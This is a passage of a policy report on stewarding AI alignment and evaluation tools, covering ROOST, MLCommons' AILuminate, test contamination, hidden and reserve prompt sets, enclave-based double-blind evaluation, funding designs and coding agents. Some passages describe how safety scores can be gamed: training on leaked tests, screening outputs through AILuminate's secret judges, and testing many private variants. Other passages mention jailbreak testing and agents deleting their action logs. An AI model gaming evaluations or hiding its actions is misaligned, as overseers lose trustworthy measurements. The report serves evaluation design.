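Discord's chief legal officer and a director at the Hewlett Foundation, a large philanthropy, co-chair ROOST's board. Other members come from organisations such as Mozilla or have held government posts. ROOST publishes the list of members, so outsiders can see where a conflict of interest might arise. Discord, for example, gave ROOST a tool and also has a senior employee co-chairing the board.

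This is a mild problem for moderation software, because Discord and every other platform that uses Osprey want it to work. The same structure would suit Petri much less, because a company that gave away an auditing tool and then co-chaired its new owner would still have influence over how the tool evaluated the company's products. A version of ROOST for alignment tools could copy ROOST's staffing and openness, but would need a stricter rule about who sits on the board.

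ROOST could also take in alignment tools that overlap with online safety, such as a test of whether a chatbot will help someone groom a child. A library for studying activations belongs only to model safety, and it would compete for attention with tools that ROOST's founding companies use every day.

### The AI Alliance's two nonprofits

IBM and Meta started the AI Alliance in 2023 as a coalition of companies, universities and other organisations that favour open AI. It later adopted a structure similar to Jupyter's by creating two nonprofits, a 501(c)(3) for research and education and a 501(c)(6) that can represent its members' interests.

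The AI Alliance's founding co-chairs came from IBM and Meta. Its leadership page also includes a former head of research and innovation at Mozilla and the chief executive of a data company. But IBM and Meta both develop models that an alignment tool might test, and the alliance exists partly to argue for openly released models. If a project it hosted showed that such models are unusually easy to misuse, the finding would embarrass the alliance, however fairly it treated the project's team.

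The alliance would be better suited to hosting shared infrastructure that doesn't rank anybody, such as a common format for test results. Its members could supply engineers as well as dues. IBM has already donated AI Fairness 360 and other safety-related toolkits to the Linux Foundation.

### How they compare as stewards

The scores in the table measure how far each of these organisations currently does a steward's jobs for the tools or projects it has taken on. None of them set out to steward alignment tools in general, so it would be unfair to mark them down for not doing so.

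| Body | Review and releases | Names and accounts | Contracts and staff | Money for upkeep | New maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meridian Labs | Strong | Partial, since the rights in Petri's name are unclear | Strong | Unclear | Untested |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strong | Strong, apart from reliance on a personal package account | Strong | Depends on ministers | Partial, with Meridian as a likely successor |
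| Generality Labs | Strong for the old collection, weak for the register | Partial | Strong | Weak in 2025, under Arcadia | Partial |
| Ashgro and Anti Entropy | None | Possible | Strong | Passes on grants that projects win | None |
| ROOST | Strong, for online safety | Strong | Strong | Strong at launch | Promising, with a paid community manager |
| AI Alliance | Depends on members' staff | Possible | Possible | Possible through dues | Untested |

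Adding up the entries would be misleading, because strength in one column may not make up for weakness in another. A fiscal sponsor can't release new versions of the software, however well it keeps the accounts. In 2025, Inspect Evals had capable reviewers and a legal home but still nearly ran out of people to answer bug reports.

Meridian comes closest to doing the whole job of looking after alignment software, and it has gathered several tools that fit together technically. But it is young, and it depends on one engineer heavily enough to worry an Apache reviewer. It could strengthen its position with little effort by publishing the names of its board members and largest funders, and the rule for changing Petri's seeds.

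The last column has the fewest good entries, which harms small libraries most. If Larson stopped maintaining TransformerLens, a sponsor such as Ashgro could keep a grant safe, but nobody would be responsible for finding a new maintainer.

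## Safety datasets and hidden test questions

Users soon notice when an interpretability library falls behind new models, but they may not notice when a set of test questions becomes useless. This can happen even if its files haven't changed, because models may have trained on the questions. Datasets also raise problems that code rarely does. Some safety prompts are dangerous to publish or contain facts about real people, and correcting an answer key changes scores that researchers have already published.

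### How a published test loses its value

AI companies train models on enormous amounts of web text, so a test that researchers post online can end up in the training data even if nobody means to cheat. Researchers call this contamination.

Suppose a model would deceive the user in 20% of the situations in a test. If it learned the expected responses to half of the prompts during training, it will deceive the user in only about 10% of them, although it treats real users no better than before. Such contamination makes a model look safer than it is, just as it makes a model look cleverer than it is on a maths test, and a company may release the model partly because of its safety score.

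*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that scores rise with the amount of contamination and that larger models gain more from it.

The obvious remedy is a hidden test set, which the steward never publishes, but its questions can still leak when a proprietary model is tested. Such a model usually runs on its owner's servers, so the owner receives every prompt in plain text. Even if the owner promises in good faith not to keep the prompts, they could end up in a later training run because of a badly configured log.

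### Dangerous prompts, personal data and wrong answers

A test of whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent needs realistic requests for help. The requests may be fairly harmless, but a good answer key might include the correct steps. A steward that publishes the key can't take it back, because other people will have copies.

Personal data raises a similar difficulty. If researchers build a test from real chatbot conversations, it may include a user's name and illness. European law often gives that user a right to have the data erased, but the steward can't delete copies that other people hold.

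Correcting ten errors in the answer key to a 500-question test can move a model's score by up to two percentage points in either direction, enough to reverse the order of two models that were a point apart. A steward that kept each model's answers can rescore them in an afternoon. If it kept only the total scores, it has to run the test again, and some of the models may no longer be available.

### What a data steward does

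| Task | What the steward has to do | Does it fit a rule that everything is open? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking rights | Find out who owns each prompt and whether it describes a real person | Yes |
| Versioning | Number each edition and keep the old ones | Yes, for public questions |
| Deciding on access | Vet people who ask for hazardous material, and refuse some | No |
| Keeping a hidden set | Store the questions securely and limit who sees them | No |
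| Running submissions | Test models for people who can't see the questions | Partly, since the code can be open |
| Publishing corrections | Announce errors and rescore earlier results | Mostly, though it can only describe an error in a hidden question |
| Retiring a benchmark | Announce that new scores no longer mean much | Yes, and it can then publish most of the hidden questions |

Hosts such as NumFOCUS require projects to use an open licence, and a test of weapons knowledge that is shared only with vetted researchers does not meet that requirement. Foundations do normally withhold the details of a security flaw until developers have fixed it. Hidden test questions need to stay secret for years, which a foundation could in principle allow if the project promised to publish them when the test was retired. Hazardous material would need a permanent exception. It would be simpler for the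 foundation to hold the code and public examples while another body holds the hidden questions and hazardous material.

In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, entrants submit code that predicts whether an AI system answered a question correctly, and the platform runs it on unreleased responses. This works because the entries are small programs; a company is unlikely to upload its best model on the same terms. A steward that runs submissions also has to limit how often each entrant may try, because hidden questions alone don't stop an entrant from testing many versions and publishing the best result. Trask and colleagues point to Singh and colleagues' finding that one leading laboratory did this with 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking.

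Retiring a test well is easier. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, among its "legacy" tests, and the firm's current index uses a version called HLE-Diamond. The firm still documents the legacy tests, so a reader who finds an old score can look up how the firm produced it.

### The Linux Foundation's data licences

Software licences don't suit data well, because they refer to things like source code, and countries differ on how far copyright protects a collection of facts. The Linux Foundation therefore wrote the Community Data License Agreement, which comes in two forms. The permissive form lets people use, change and share the data if they pass on the text of the agreement. The sharing form also requires anyone who republishes the data, changed or not, to use the same terms. Neither form restricts what people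 produce by analysing the data, such as a trained model.

Open licences suit most datasets, which people publish for others to train on, but they suit tests badly because a company could train on every question without breaking the licence. A steward could add a ban on training, but the licence would then no longer be open, and test questions would still get into training data by accident.

Open data accounts for only 2% of the Linux Foundation's projects, or about 30. In the foundation's 2025 annual report, executive director Jim Zemlin concedes that open source lacks a good answer on how AI builders can get data at scale. The steward of a hidden test has nearly the opposite problem, which is keeping data away from AI builders.

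### AILuminate at MLCommons

MLCommons is probably the closest thing to an established steward of safety test data. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI systems, and was founded in 2020. Like the Linux Foundation, it is a 501(c)(6) trade association. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable response to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and weapons of mass destruction.

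MLCommons' *Get Involved* page lists membership dues of $90,000 a year for companies with at least 500 employees, plus $90,000 to join, and $18,000 a year plus $18,000 to join for those with 10 to 499. According to the page, prices would rise from June 2025. Academics join free and can vote. Nonprofits and government bodies generally pay the same as companies of their size but, unlike them, cannot vote. A large public testing institute would therefore pay $180,000 in its first year, but it could help write AILuminate without joining.

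*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that three contractors wrote most of the prompts and that MLCommons owns them. MLCommons randomly divided the 24,000 English prompts into a practice set and an official set, each with 12,000 prompts, or 1,000 per hazard. Some prompts ask for harmful help outright, and others use a simple trick, such as having the user claim to be an AI safety researcher.

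MLCommons at first published 1,200 of its 12,000 practice prompts and gave out the rest on request. It now describes all of them as public. It keeps the official set of prompts confidential. It also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set or use to check whether a model has learned the old ones.

MLCommons runs the official test itself, and companies apply through a form. An open-source program called ModelBench sends the prompts to the chatbot and passes the responses to a panel of AI judges. MLCommons keeps secret which models are on the panel and how their verdicts are combined. A company that knew this could run its chatbot's answers through the same judges, block any that they flagged, and get a perfect score for a chatbot that was still unsafe in other ways.

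The grade depends on the share of responses that the judges consider violations. Every grade except the highest is relative to a reference score. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. The last column below assumes that this reference is 240 violating responses to the 12,000 official prompts, or 2%.

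| Grade | Rule | Violations out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---:|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses | 0–12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13–120 |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference | 121–359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference | 360–719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 720 or more |

If better small models later halved the reference to 120 violations, a chatbot with 200 would drop from Good to Fair without having changed. Updating the reference raises the standard over time, but it makes a grade hard to interpret without its version number. MLCommons requires companies to give the version and to label results from retired versions as obsolete. A company that breaks the rules can lose the right to use the AILuminate name or be permanently banned.

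The judges make mistakes, mostly by marking acceptable responses as violations. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error can span more than one grade. The judges make this error just as often on the reference models, which removes much of the bias but not the uncertainty.

MLCommons has published safety results for English and French, and its work on Chinese and Hindi is less far along. Its draft *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* repeats the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The draft does not name the systems tested, none of which earned an Excellent for safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models got Good or Very Good in ordinary use, and that all the tested models did worse under attack. A buyer who sees only the grade for ordinary use could easily overestimate how well a chatbot resists a determined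 user.

In February, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers will be able to practise on private benchmarks and then take an official test, and a risk label will summarise the result for non-specialists. The announcement gave no prices.

### Is it independent enough?

The case against AILuminate's independence rests largely on MLCommons's own disclosures. Companies that sell AI systems provide much of its funding, and their employees helped write the benchmark. Staff of Google, Meta and Nvidia co-wrote the AILuminate paper, which lists Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, with a Google affiliation. Sponsors could choose to include their systems in the first round of results. MLCommons also held no public comment period, which the paper lists among its limitations.

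MLCommons replies that the analysis is independent and that the tested models were not exposed to the prompts or the judges in advance, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Its choice of models and development partner supports this reply. The first round covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest in them, and included an older model from a nonprofit as a control. MLCommons developed the benchmark with the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a Singaporean government agency, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

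The reply is a good answer to the suspicion that companies saw the questions early, but it doesn't address who decides what counts as a violation. Under AILuminate's rules, medical advice is acceptable if it comes with a disclaimer, and the judges don't consider whether it is true. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose and adds "consult a doctor" could pass. The reason may be that medical facts are hard to check automatically, and nothing suggests that companies pushed for the rule, but it is convenient for them. MLCommons, which owns the benchmark, gives no vote to public bodies that pay dues. Giving them one would probably do more for its credibility than further assurances about secrecy.

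### Testing a model without revealing the questions

MLCommons tested some of the systems in its first round through their owners' online interfaces, so it had to send hidden prompts to companies it was grading. A company that instead gave the tester a copy of its model would risk losing its most valuable property. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

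A pilot that Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced in August avoids both. It uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the cloud company operating the machine can't read it. The test runs roughly as follows:

1. One party starts the enclave, and the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running inside.
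2. Both parties check the fingerprint against the software they agreed on.
3. The company uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both encrypted.
4. The code runs only after both have approved it.
5. The results go to whoever the parties have chosen, and the enclave shuts down.

Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, supplied AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had processed, and its staff judged the responses. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate private set on the same model. An earlier pilot in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, used GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of data.

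AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its own service verified the signature. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting all of it. The pilot therefore protects better against an accidental leak than against deliberate cheating by Google. Using a different company's cloud would help prevent such cheating. Encryption adds less than 5% to computing costs, so these were not the obstacle. Legal agreements and code review took the most effort, and that work suits an organisation with a lawyer and an engineer.

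### A shared format for results

Even when a test's questions stay secret, its scores are confusing if nobody records how the test was run. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B model, which scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on the same general-knowledge test because the two reports used different software to run it.

Every Eval Ever is a shared format for evaluation results, with a public database, from the EvalEval Coalition. The coalition's *Introducing Evaluation Cards* lists the group's hosts as Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI. Each record shows who ran the test, whether they also made the model, how they accessed it, which settings they used and how to interpret the score, including whether lower is better. Converters translate logs from Inspect and other common frameworks into this format.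 By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results.

Once the project accepts a record, contributors can change it only by publishing a correction or retraction, so readers can see both the old score and why it was wrong. A steward who corrects an answer key needs much the same procedure. The format can also store every prompt and response, which would let others rescore a model without running it again. For a hidden test, the steward has to leave out the prompts and responses, so outsiders have to take the score on trust.

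The database has also shown how little model providers report. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, they named the platform that served their model 2% of the time and gave the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, less than 25% of the time. The team estimates that reproducing the results could cost up to $370,000, even without the most expensive kinds of test.

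The coalition works with little money. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $63,000 grant, which is less than one large company's annual dues at MLCommons. The grant pays for Eval Cards, a public dashboard where policymakers can read and compare results. Founders Pledge also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has adopted the format. As the funder, Founders Pledge is well placed to know this, but it also has an interest in its grantee looking successful. "Adopted" could also mean anything from using the format for every test to being able to read the files. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, dariocava and colleagues, 2026) suggests that British testers are interested as well.

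A software foundation could host this format without bending any rules, because the format itself contains nothing secret.

### Splitting 1,000 prompts

Suppose a research group has written 1,000 prompts meant to get a model to deceive its user, and wants the test to stay useful. It could sort the prompts by type of deception and then randomly divide each type among the parts of the test, so that all the parts are equally hard.

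| Part | Who holds it | Who may see it | What triggers replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 public examples | A software foundation, with the code | Anyone | They become outdated or contain errors |
| 500 official prompts | A nonprofit data steward | Two named staff members, and the tested company if it won't use an enclave | A leak, a suspicious gap in scores, or two years of use |
| 300 reserve prompts | The steward, encrypted, with a university holding half of the key | Nobody, until both agree to open a batch | Use, since a batch then joins the official set |

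The group's members have seen everything, so they should sign a confidentiality agreement and tell the steward if they join an AI company. The public part should never include prompts whose answers contain hazardous details.

To check for contamination, the steward opens 100 reserve prompts and runs them alongside the official 500. Say a new model deceives the user in 20 of the official prompts (4%) and 12 of the reserve prompts (12%). With samples this small, chance alone fairly often produces a gap of about 3.4 points (one standard error), so a gap of 8 points is suspicious but not conclusive. The reserve prompts might also be harder, which the steward can check by running both sets on an older model that finished training before anyone wrote the prompts. If the older model shows no gap, the new one has probably learned some of the official prompts.

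This check uses up its 100 fresh prompts if the company's servers receive them, so the reserve lasts for only three checks. If the check ran in an enclave, the steward could reuse the prompts.

Asking fewer questions would also help. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied eight safety benchmarks on 192 models and found that about ten prompts, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score on several of the benchmarks. The steward could therefore show each company only a small part of the official set. But the most informative prompts would be used most often, so they would be the first to lose their value as hidden questions. Ten prompts are also too few to directly observe a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations.

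When the reserve runs out, the group has to pay for new prompts or retire the test. If it retires the test, the steward can publish all the non-hazardous prompts with the models' responses, so researchers can check the scoring themselves.

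## Whether a dedicated neutral steward would work

The 1,000 deception prompts needed two hosts, because a software foundation can hold the code but its open licences don't suit hidden questions. A dedicated steward could hold both the code and the hidden questions. It would mainly look after alignment tools that other people wrote, under rules that keep it neutral. Meridian Labs comes closest to this, but outsiders can't yet check who funds or governs it.

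### What people have proposed

No published proposal appears to describe a dedicated neutral steward in full. The closest is *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), which Abbas, Waggoner and Olive wrote after eight months of maintaining Inspect Evals. They called for shared infrastructure with sustained, coordinated funding. They also wanted a common database of trusted results and one agreed way to use private test sets. They did not say who would own any of this or give a budget.

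Other plans cover related work. *An International Collaborative Hub for Advancing AI Safety* proposes Ethics Nexus, a club in which AI companies would contribute original safety research in return for access to other members' contributions. Smaller firms and university groups would contribute less and mostly see less. Ethics Nexus would circulate findings, but nobody in it would be responsible for repairing software libraries.

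In June the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Appia develops testing criteria and specifications for auditing AI systems, which is different from maintaining the software that runs the tests. In August the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) set out a draft plan for organisations to learn confidentially from AI security incidents.

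### Five designs for the same job

Suppose each design has to keep three tools working, with one full-time engineer per tool. At the rate Inspect Evals planned to spend in 2025, each engineer would cost about £120,000 a year, or £360,000 for all three. A steward with its own office would need perhaps £400,000 more, assuming it employs a director, a technical lead and an administrator at the same rate and spends £40,000 on lawyers, insurance and an audit.

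The times and costs below are rough estimates based on those figures. The sponsor's programme and the public institute each need a technical lead but no separate office. The first two designs include a 10% fee.

| Design | Set-up time | Cost a year | Who controls it | What it would accept | How it could fail |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Existing software foundation | Six months to two years | £400,000 | The host's board, with maintainers in charge of the code | Open code with maintainers at several institutions | The tool gets a legal home but no new maintainer |
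| Programme inside an AI safety fiscal sponsor | Three to six months | £530,000 | The sponsor's board | Small libraries, even with one maintainer | The sponsor loses money or closes |
| Specialist nonprofit that employs maintainers | Six to twelve months | £760,000 | Its own board | Anything its engineers can maintain, including hidden tests | Its founder or main donor leaves |
| New foundation with company members | Two months to a year | £760,000 or more | The companies that pay dues | Shared formats and infrastructure, and less readily tests that rank members | Laboratories stay away, or join and protect their scores |
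| Publicly funded body | Months inside an existing institute, years for a new one | £480,000 inside an institute | Ministers and officials | Tools that government testers need | A government cuts the budget |

An existing foundation is the cheapest option, but the hardest job, maintaining the tools, would stay with the people who do it now. NumFOCUS and the Python Software Foundation are closed to new projects, and Apache wouldn't pay the three engineers. Even a foundation that accepts new projects would expect the tools to come with maintainers.

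A fiscal sponsor could start sooner because it already has a bank account, contracts and a payroll. It would have to hire a technical lead who notices when a library has stopped supporting new models. But the programme would share the sponsor's finances, and sponsors can fail. WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’* describes FNC, a sponsor in Philadelphia that lost more than $400,000 belonging to the small nonprofits it served. FNC's chief executive couldn't say when it would raise the money to help them. The founder of one group said people had laid off staff and had to move home.

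The specialist nonprofit has the most freedom to choose tools by need, but it also has to raise the most money from donors. ROOST, a nonprofit for online safety software, started with $28 million, which shows that large sums are available for shared tools. At the exchange rate in the Inspect Evals proposal, that amount would pay for the specialist nonprofit for more than 25 years. However, online platforms use ROOST's software every day, and few companies would miss an interpretability library as quickly.

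Company members could cover the cost. Three members paying $350,000 each, the price for founding Platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation, would bring in about £777,000 a year. The legal work need not take long. According to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which aims to improve security tools for open-source projects, moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, about five weeks after Nvidia launched it in July.

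Signing up the right companies is harder. Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral joined Nvidia's alliance, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Anthropic's chief executive said he was worried about people using openly released models as weapons. This problem would be worse for a steward of alignment tools. The leading laboratories would have no stake in accepting its results unless they joined, and joining would mean funding the organization that examines them and voting on its budget.

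A public body has no such conflict, and the UK AI Security Institute already does much of this work for Inspect. But Founders Pledge warned in 2026 that political support for Britain's AI safety institutions had weakened and that years of work could quickly be undone. It gave a think tank $100,000 to defend them. Tax can also reduce the money available if the institute pays someone else to do the work. A £360,000 contract that includes 20% value-added tax leaves £300,000, and the £60,000 difference would pay for half an engineer.

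### Could it live on fees?

A steward charging 10% would earn £36,000 a year from a project the size of Inspect Evals, which has a budget of £360,000. It would need twelve such projects to cover the £400,000 cost of its office, since eleven would leave it £4,000 short.

| Fee | Income per project | Result with 3 projects | Result with 6 | Result with 12 | Projects needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
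| 5% | £18,000 | −£346,000 | −£292,000 | −£184,000 | 23 |
| 10% | £36,000 | −£292,000 | −£184,000 | +£32,000 | 12 |
| 15% | £54,000 | −£238,000 | −£76,000 | +£248,000 | 8 |

The 10% rate is realistic. According to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*, that AI safety group budgeted $107,600, or 11% of its spending, for fiscal sponsorship and other indirect costs. Raising the fee to 15% would help the steward, but it would cost a project the size of Inspect Evals £54,000, nearly half the cost of an engineer.

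Whether a dedicated steward could support itself depends mainly on how much money passes through it. At a 10% fee, projects would have to spend £4 million a year through the steward to cover a £400,000 office. By comparison, Founders Pledge's five frontier AI grants in the first half of 2026 came to about $1.16 million, or roughly £860,000. Most of this paid for new evaluations and policy work. FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000 to test how well models manipulate people, while the only grant for shared infrastructure, Eval Cards, was $63,000.

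Smaller projects would make it harder for the steward to cover its costs. A two-person library that spends £150,000 a year would pay £15,000, so the steward would need 27 such projects. Each would bring nearly as many contracts and questions as a large project, and an office of three people couldn't handle 27. A steward funded by fees would therefore have a reason to prefer large, well-funded projects and turn away the libraries most likely to be abandoned. It would also be financially fragile, because losing two of its twelve projects would turn a surplus of £32,000 into a deficit of £40,000.

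A core grant, which pays for the office instead of a particular project, considerably reduces the number of projects the steward needs. With a grant of £200,000 a year, the steward needs six projects at the 10% rate. With £300,000, it needs three and ends the year with £8,000 to spare. If a grant covered the whole £400,000, the steward could charge nothing and choose tools by how many researchers depend on them.

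A funder should compare a steward with spending the same money on engineers. Three projects at £360,000 each and a £300,000 core grant total £1.38 million, enough for eleven and a half engineers. A steward's office would take £400,000 of that, leaving enough for about eight. The steward is worth funding only if eight engineers and an office would achieve more than eleven and a half engineers without one. They might, since the office includes a technical lead and would handle accounts and contracts that the projects would otherwise have to do themselves. But at this scale, better bookkeeping alone wouldn't justify the expense.

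### What the money would have to buy

The best argument for funding a dedicated steward is continuity. Duong, who helps maintain SAELens, got 56 changes merged into Inspect and related projects, and Meridian Labs built on some of his work. He reported working without pay for five months while he looked for long-term funding. An organisation with several tools could have given him a year's contract and moved him between them as their needs changed.

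A dedicated steward could also turn part-time jobs into full-time ones. In the Manifund plan for Inspect Evals, only the technical lead would work full-time, and the other engineers would work 4 to 30 hours a week. One of those engineers also had contract work with Anthropic. There is no sign that this affected any test, but a steward should have a rule that engineers working for a company can't edit tests used to evaluate that company's models.

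Legal and security work is easier to share than programming. One lawyer can write a contributor agreement for ten tools, and one negotiation with a model provider can stop it from blocking any of the ten groups of researchers. Companies will also pay for security when they depend on the same software. The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from several large organisations for open-source security. A steward could apply to such a fund on behalf of libraries too small to apply themselves.

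It is harder to judge whether neutral ownership makes rivals accept a tool's results. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models sabotage AI research. But a government institute isn't a competitor, and nobody appears to have measured acceptance among rival laboratories. A fairly easy test would be whether Google, OpenAI and xAI start publishing Petri results for their own models. If none of them has done so two years after the handover, neutral ownership has probably increased acceptance less than its supporters hoped.

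### Reasons not to build one

There may be too few mature tools to support a dedicated steward. Inspect, Scout, Petri and Bloom already have organisations with staff behind them, a university supports nnsight, and EleutherAI maintains its own harness. That leaves TransformerLens, SAELens and perhaps Inspect Evals, if Generality Labs wanted to give it up. Supporters can reply that more tools would mature if somebody maintained them, since people rarely rely on a library that might be unmaintained in a year. This is a good reason to start with three tools and a core grant, but it doesn't justify a steward that needs twelve paying projects.

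A related complaint is that most research code should be abandoned early. A program written to test one hypothesis is usually no longer needed once the paper comes out, and paying to maintain it would be a waste. The steward's best answer is to be selective. It could accept only tools that three unrelated groups had used in the past six months, check this every year, and archive any that no longer qualified.

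Archiving well would be useful in itself. Abbas and colleagues asked contributors to match published scores to within 5% and found that scores often differed because the original researchers hadn't published settings such as temperature. A steward could record these settings while the researchers still remembered them, and then leave the code alone.

Funding is a more serious obstacle to neutrality. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI, raised nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Open Philanthropy also supported the volunteers who wrote tests for Inspect Evals. Malay Mail (2025) lists OpenAI, Roblox and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt among ROOST's backers. A new steward would probably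 approach many of the same donors, and might compete with its own projects for funding.

Other donors exist. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* describes Humanity AI, a coalition that includes the MacArthur and Packard foundations. These foundations don't sell AI models, but a steward would have to persuade them that maintaining test software serves their aim of giving the public more say over AI. The steward could also refuse to take more than a quarter of its core budget from any donor. For a £400,000 office, the limit would be £100,000 per donor, so it would need at least four donors and should be careful about calling itself neutral if it can't find them.

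A committee would be too slow to approve every release of a tool like Inspect, which had ten in 26 days. After its December 2025 launch, the Agentic AI Foundation reported that its members had been meeting regularly and discussing topics including when and on what terms to accept new projects. A steward can avoid much of this delay by not requiring committee approval for ordinary fixes. The committee would decide on names, budgets and changes to scoring, but if it didn't answer a scoring question within five working days, the maintainers would decide and publish their reasons.

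Putting many tools in one place also creates a single point of failure. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this about central collections of evaluations, and add that everyone who uses the same collection may inherit the same errors and overlook the same abilities. For accounts and money, there is a convincing answer to the concern about a single point of failure. The field already has 15 packages listed under one engineer's account, and a steward could give each tool several administrators, record its money separately and name a successor in advance.

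The reply is weaker on shared errors. If the steward's favoured framework scores refusals incorrectly, ten organisations using it may repeat the mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. The steward could pay a second team to rebuild its most important tests from their written descriptions and compare the scores. This might take one engineer, or £120,000 a year, and the steward would cut it first if funding fell.

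### Do coding agents remove the need?

Coding agents are AI systems that can write a change to a program, test it and submit it for review. Today's agents can do much of the routine upkeep of an alignment tool, such as repairing a test after a software update or adding support for a new model family. If agents advanced to the point where maintenance needed almost no human work, a steward that mainly employed programmers would have little to do.

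The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers for 28 months at a company that set out to double its output with AI. The company nearly doubled merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer after ten months, and the share that developers later reversed did not rise. Adopting AI increased output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the result could have been chance. Most alignment tools are young, so their gains should be closer to 44%.

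Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, because the volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose to 84%. The researchers found no sudden drop in quality, but warn that counting reversals and quick fixes would miss slower damage. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and several hundred engineers, which no alignment library has.

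AI can also help with reviewing, though it may attract more submissions to review. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied open-source projects after GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in 2025. Submissions rose sharply at first. People later submitted fewer changes, while automated accounts kept submitting more. Changes from people got through review faster, but those from automated accounts took longer. Most of these accounts followed fixed rules, and AI agents submitted only 1.7% of pull requests, so the study is better evidence about AI reviewers than about code from today's agents.

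Unwanted submissions also add to maintainers' work. Xu and colleagues mention cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, which ended its bug-bounty programme in January 2026 after a flood of poor AI-written reports. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 33,707 changes from coding agents. Maintainers merged 28.3% almost at once, but agents often abandoned a change when a reviewer gave subjective feedback. A simple model used features such as file types and the size of the change to predict which changes would take the most effort to review. If maintainers set aside the 20% it rated worst, they would catch 69% of the changes that needed the most effort.

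Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) and found that they generally didn't reject a change just because AI wrote it. The practitioners wanted evidence that a person had checked the change, could explain it and would answer for it. When that evidence is missing, the reviewer has to supply it, which the paper calls "reviewability debt". Generality Labs' rule that outsiders send logs instead of code is a sensible way to avoid this work, since a maintainer's own agent can write the fix.

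Whether agents would relieve a shortage of engineers' time depends on the volume of submissions, as a rough calculation shows. In 2025 Inspect Evals needed 68 hours of engineers' time to answer people promptly, and expected to have fewer than 45. If half of the 68 hours went on writing code and half on reviewing and deciding, and agents cut the writing by 80%, the total would fall to about 41 hours and the shortage would disappear. But if outsiders' agents also doubled the number of changes to review, the total would be about 75 hours, more than the original 68.

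### A repair that changes the score

An evaluation needs to do more than pass its own tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to ordinary software and found that many of those that passed the automated tests were not good enough to merge. Agents have improved since, and better ones should write code that maintainers like. But an evaluation's maintainers may disagree about how it should behave.

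Suppose a test measures how often an AI agent deletes the logs that record its actions. A typical model did this in 4% of runs. Then a software update broke the delete command, and for six months every model scored a perfect 0%. A check that allows differences of up to five percentage points won't flag the drop.

A coding agent could find and repair the command in ten minutes. The steward then has to decide what to do about the scores from those six months, and companies may have quoted some of them when they released a model. It could withdraw all the scores or rerun the models that are still available. It also has to give the repaired test a new version number and explain why the average suddenly rose.

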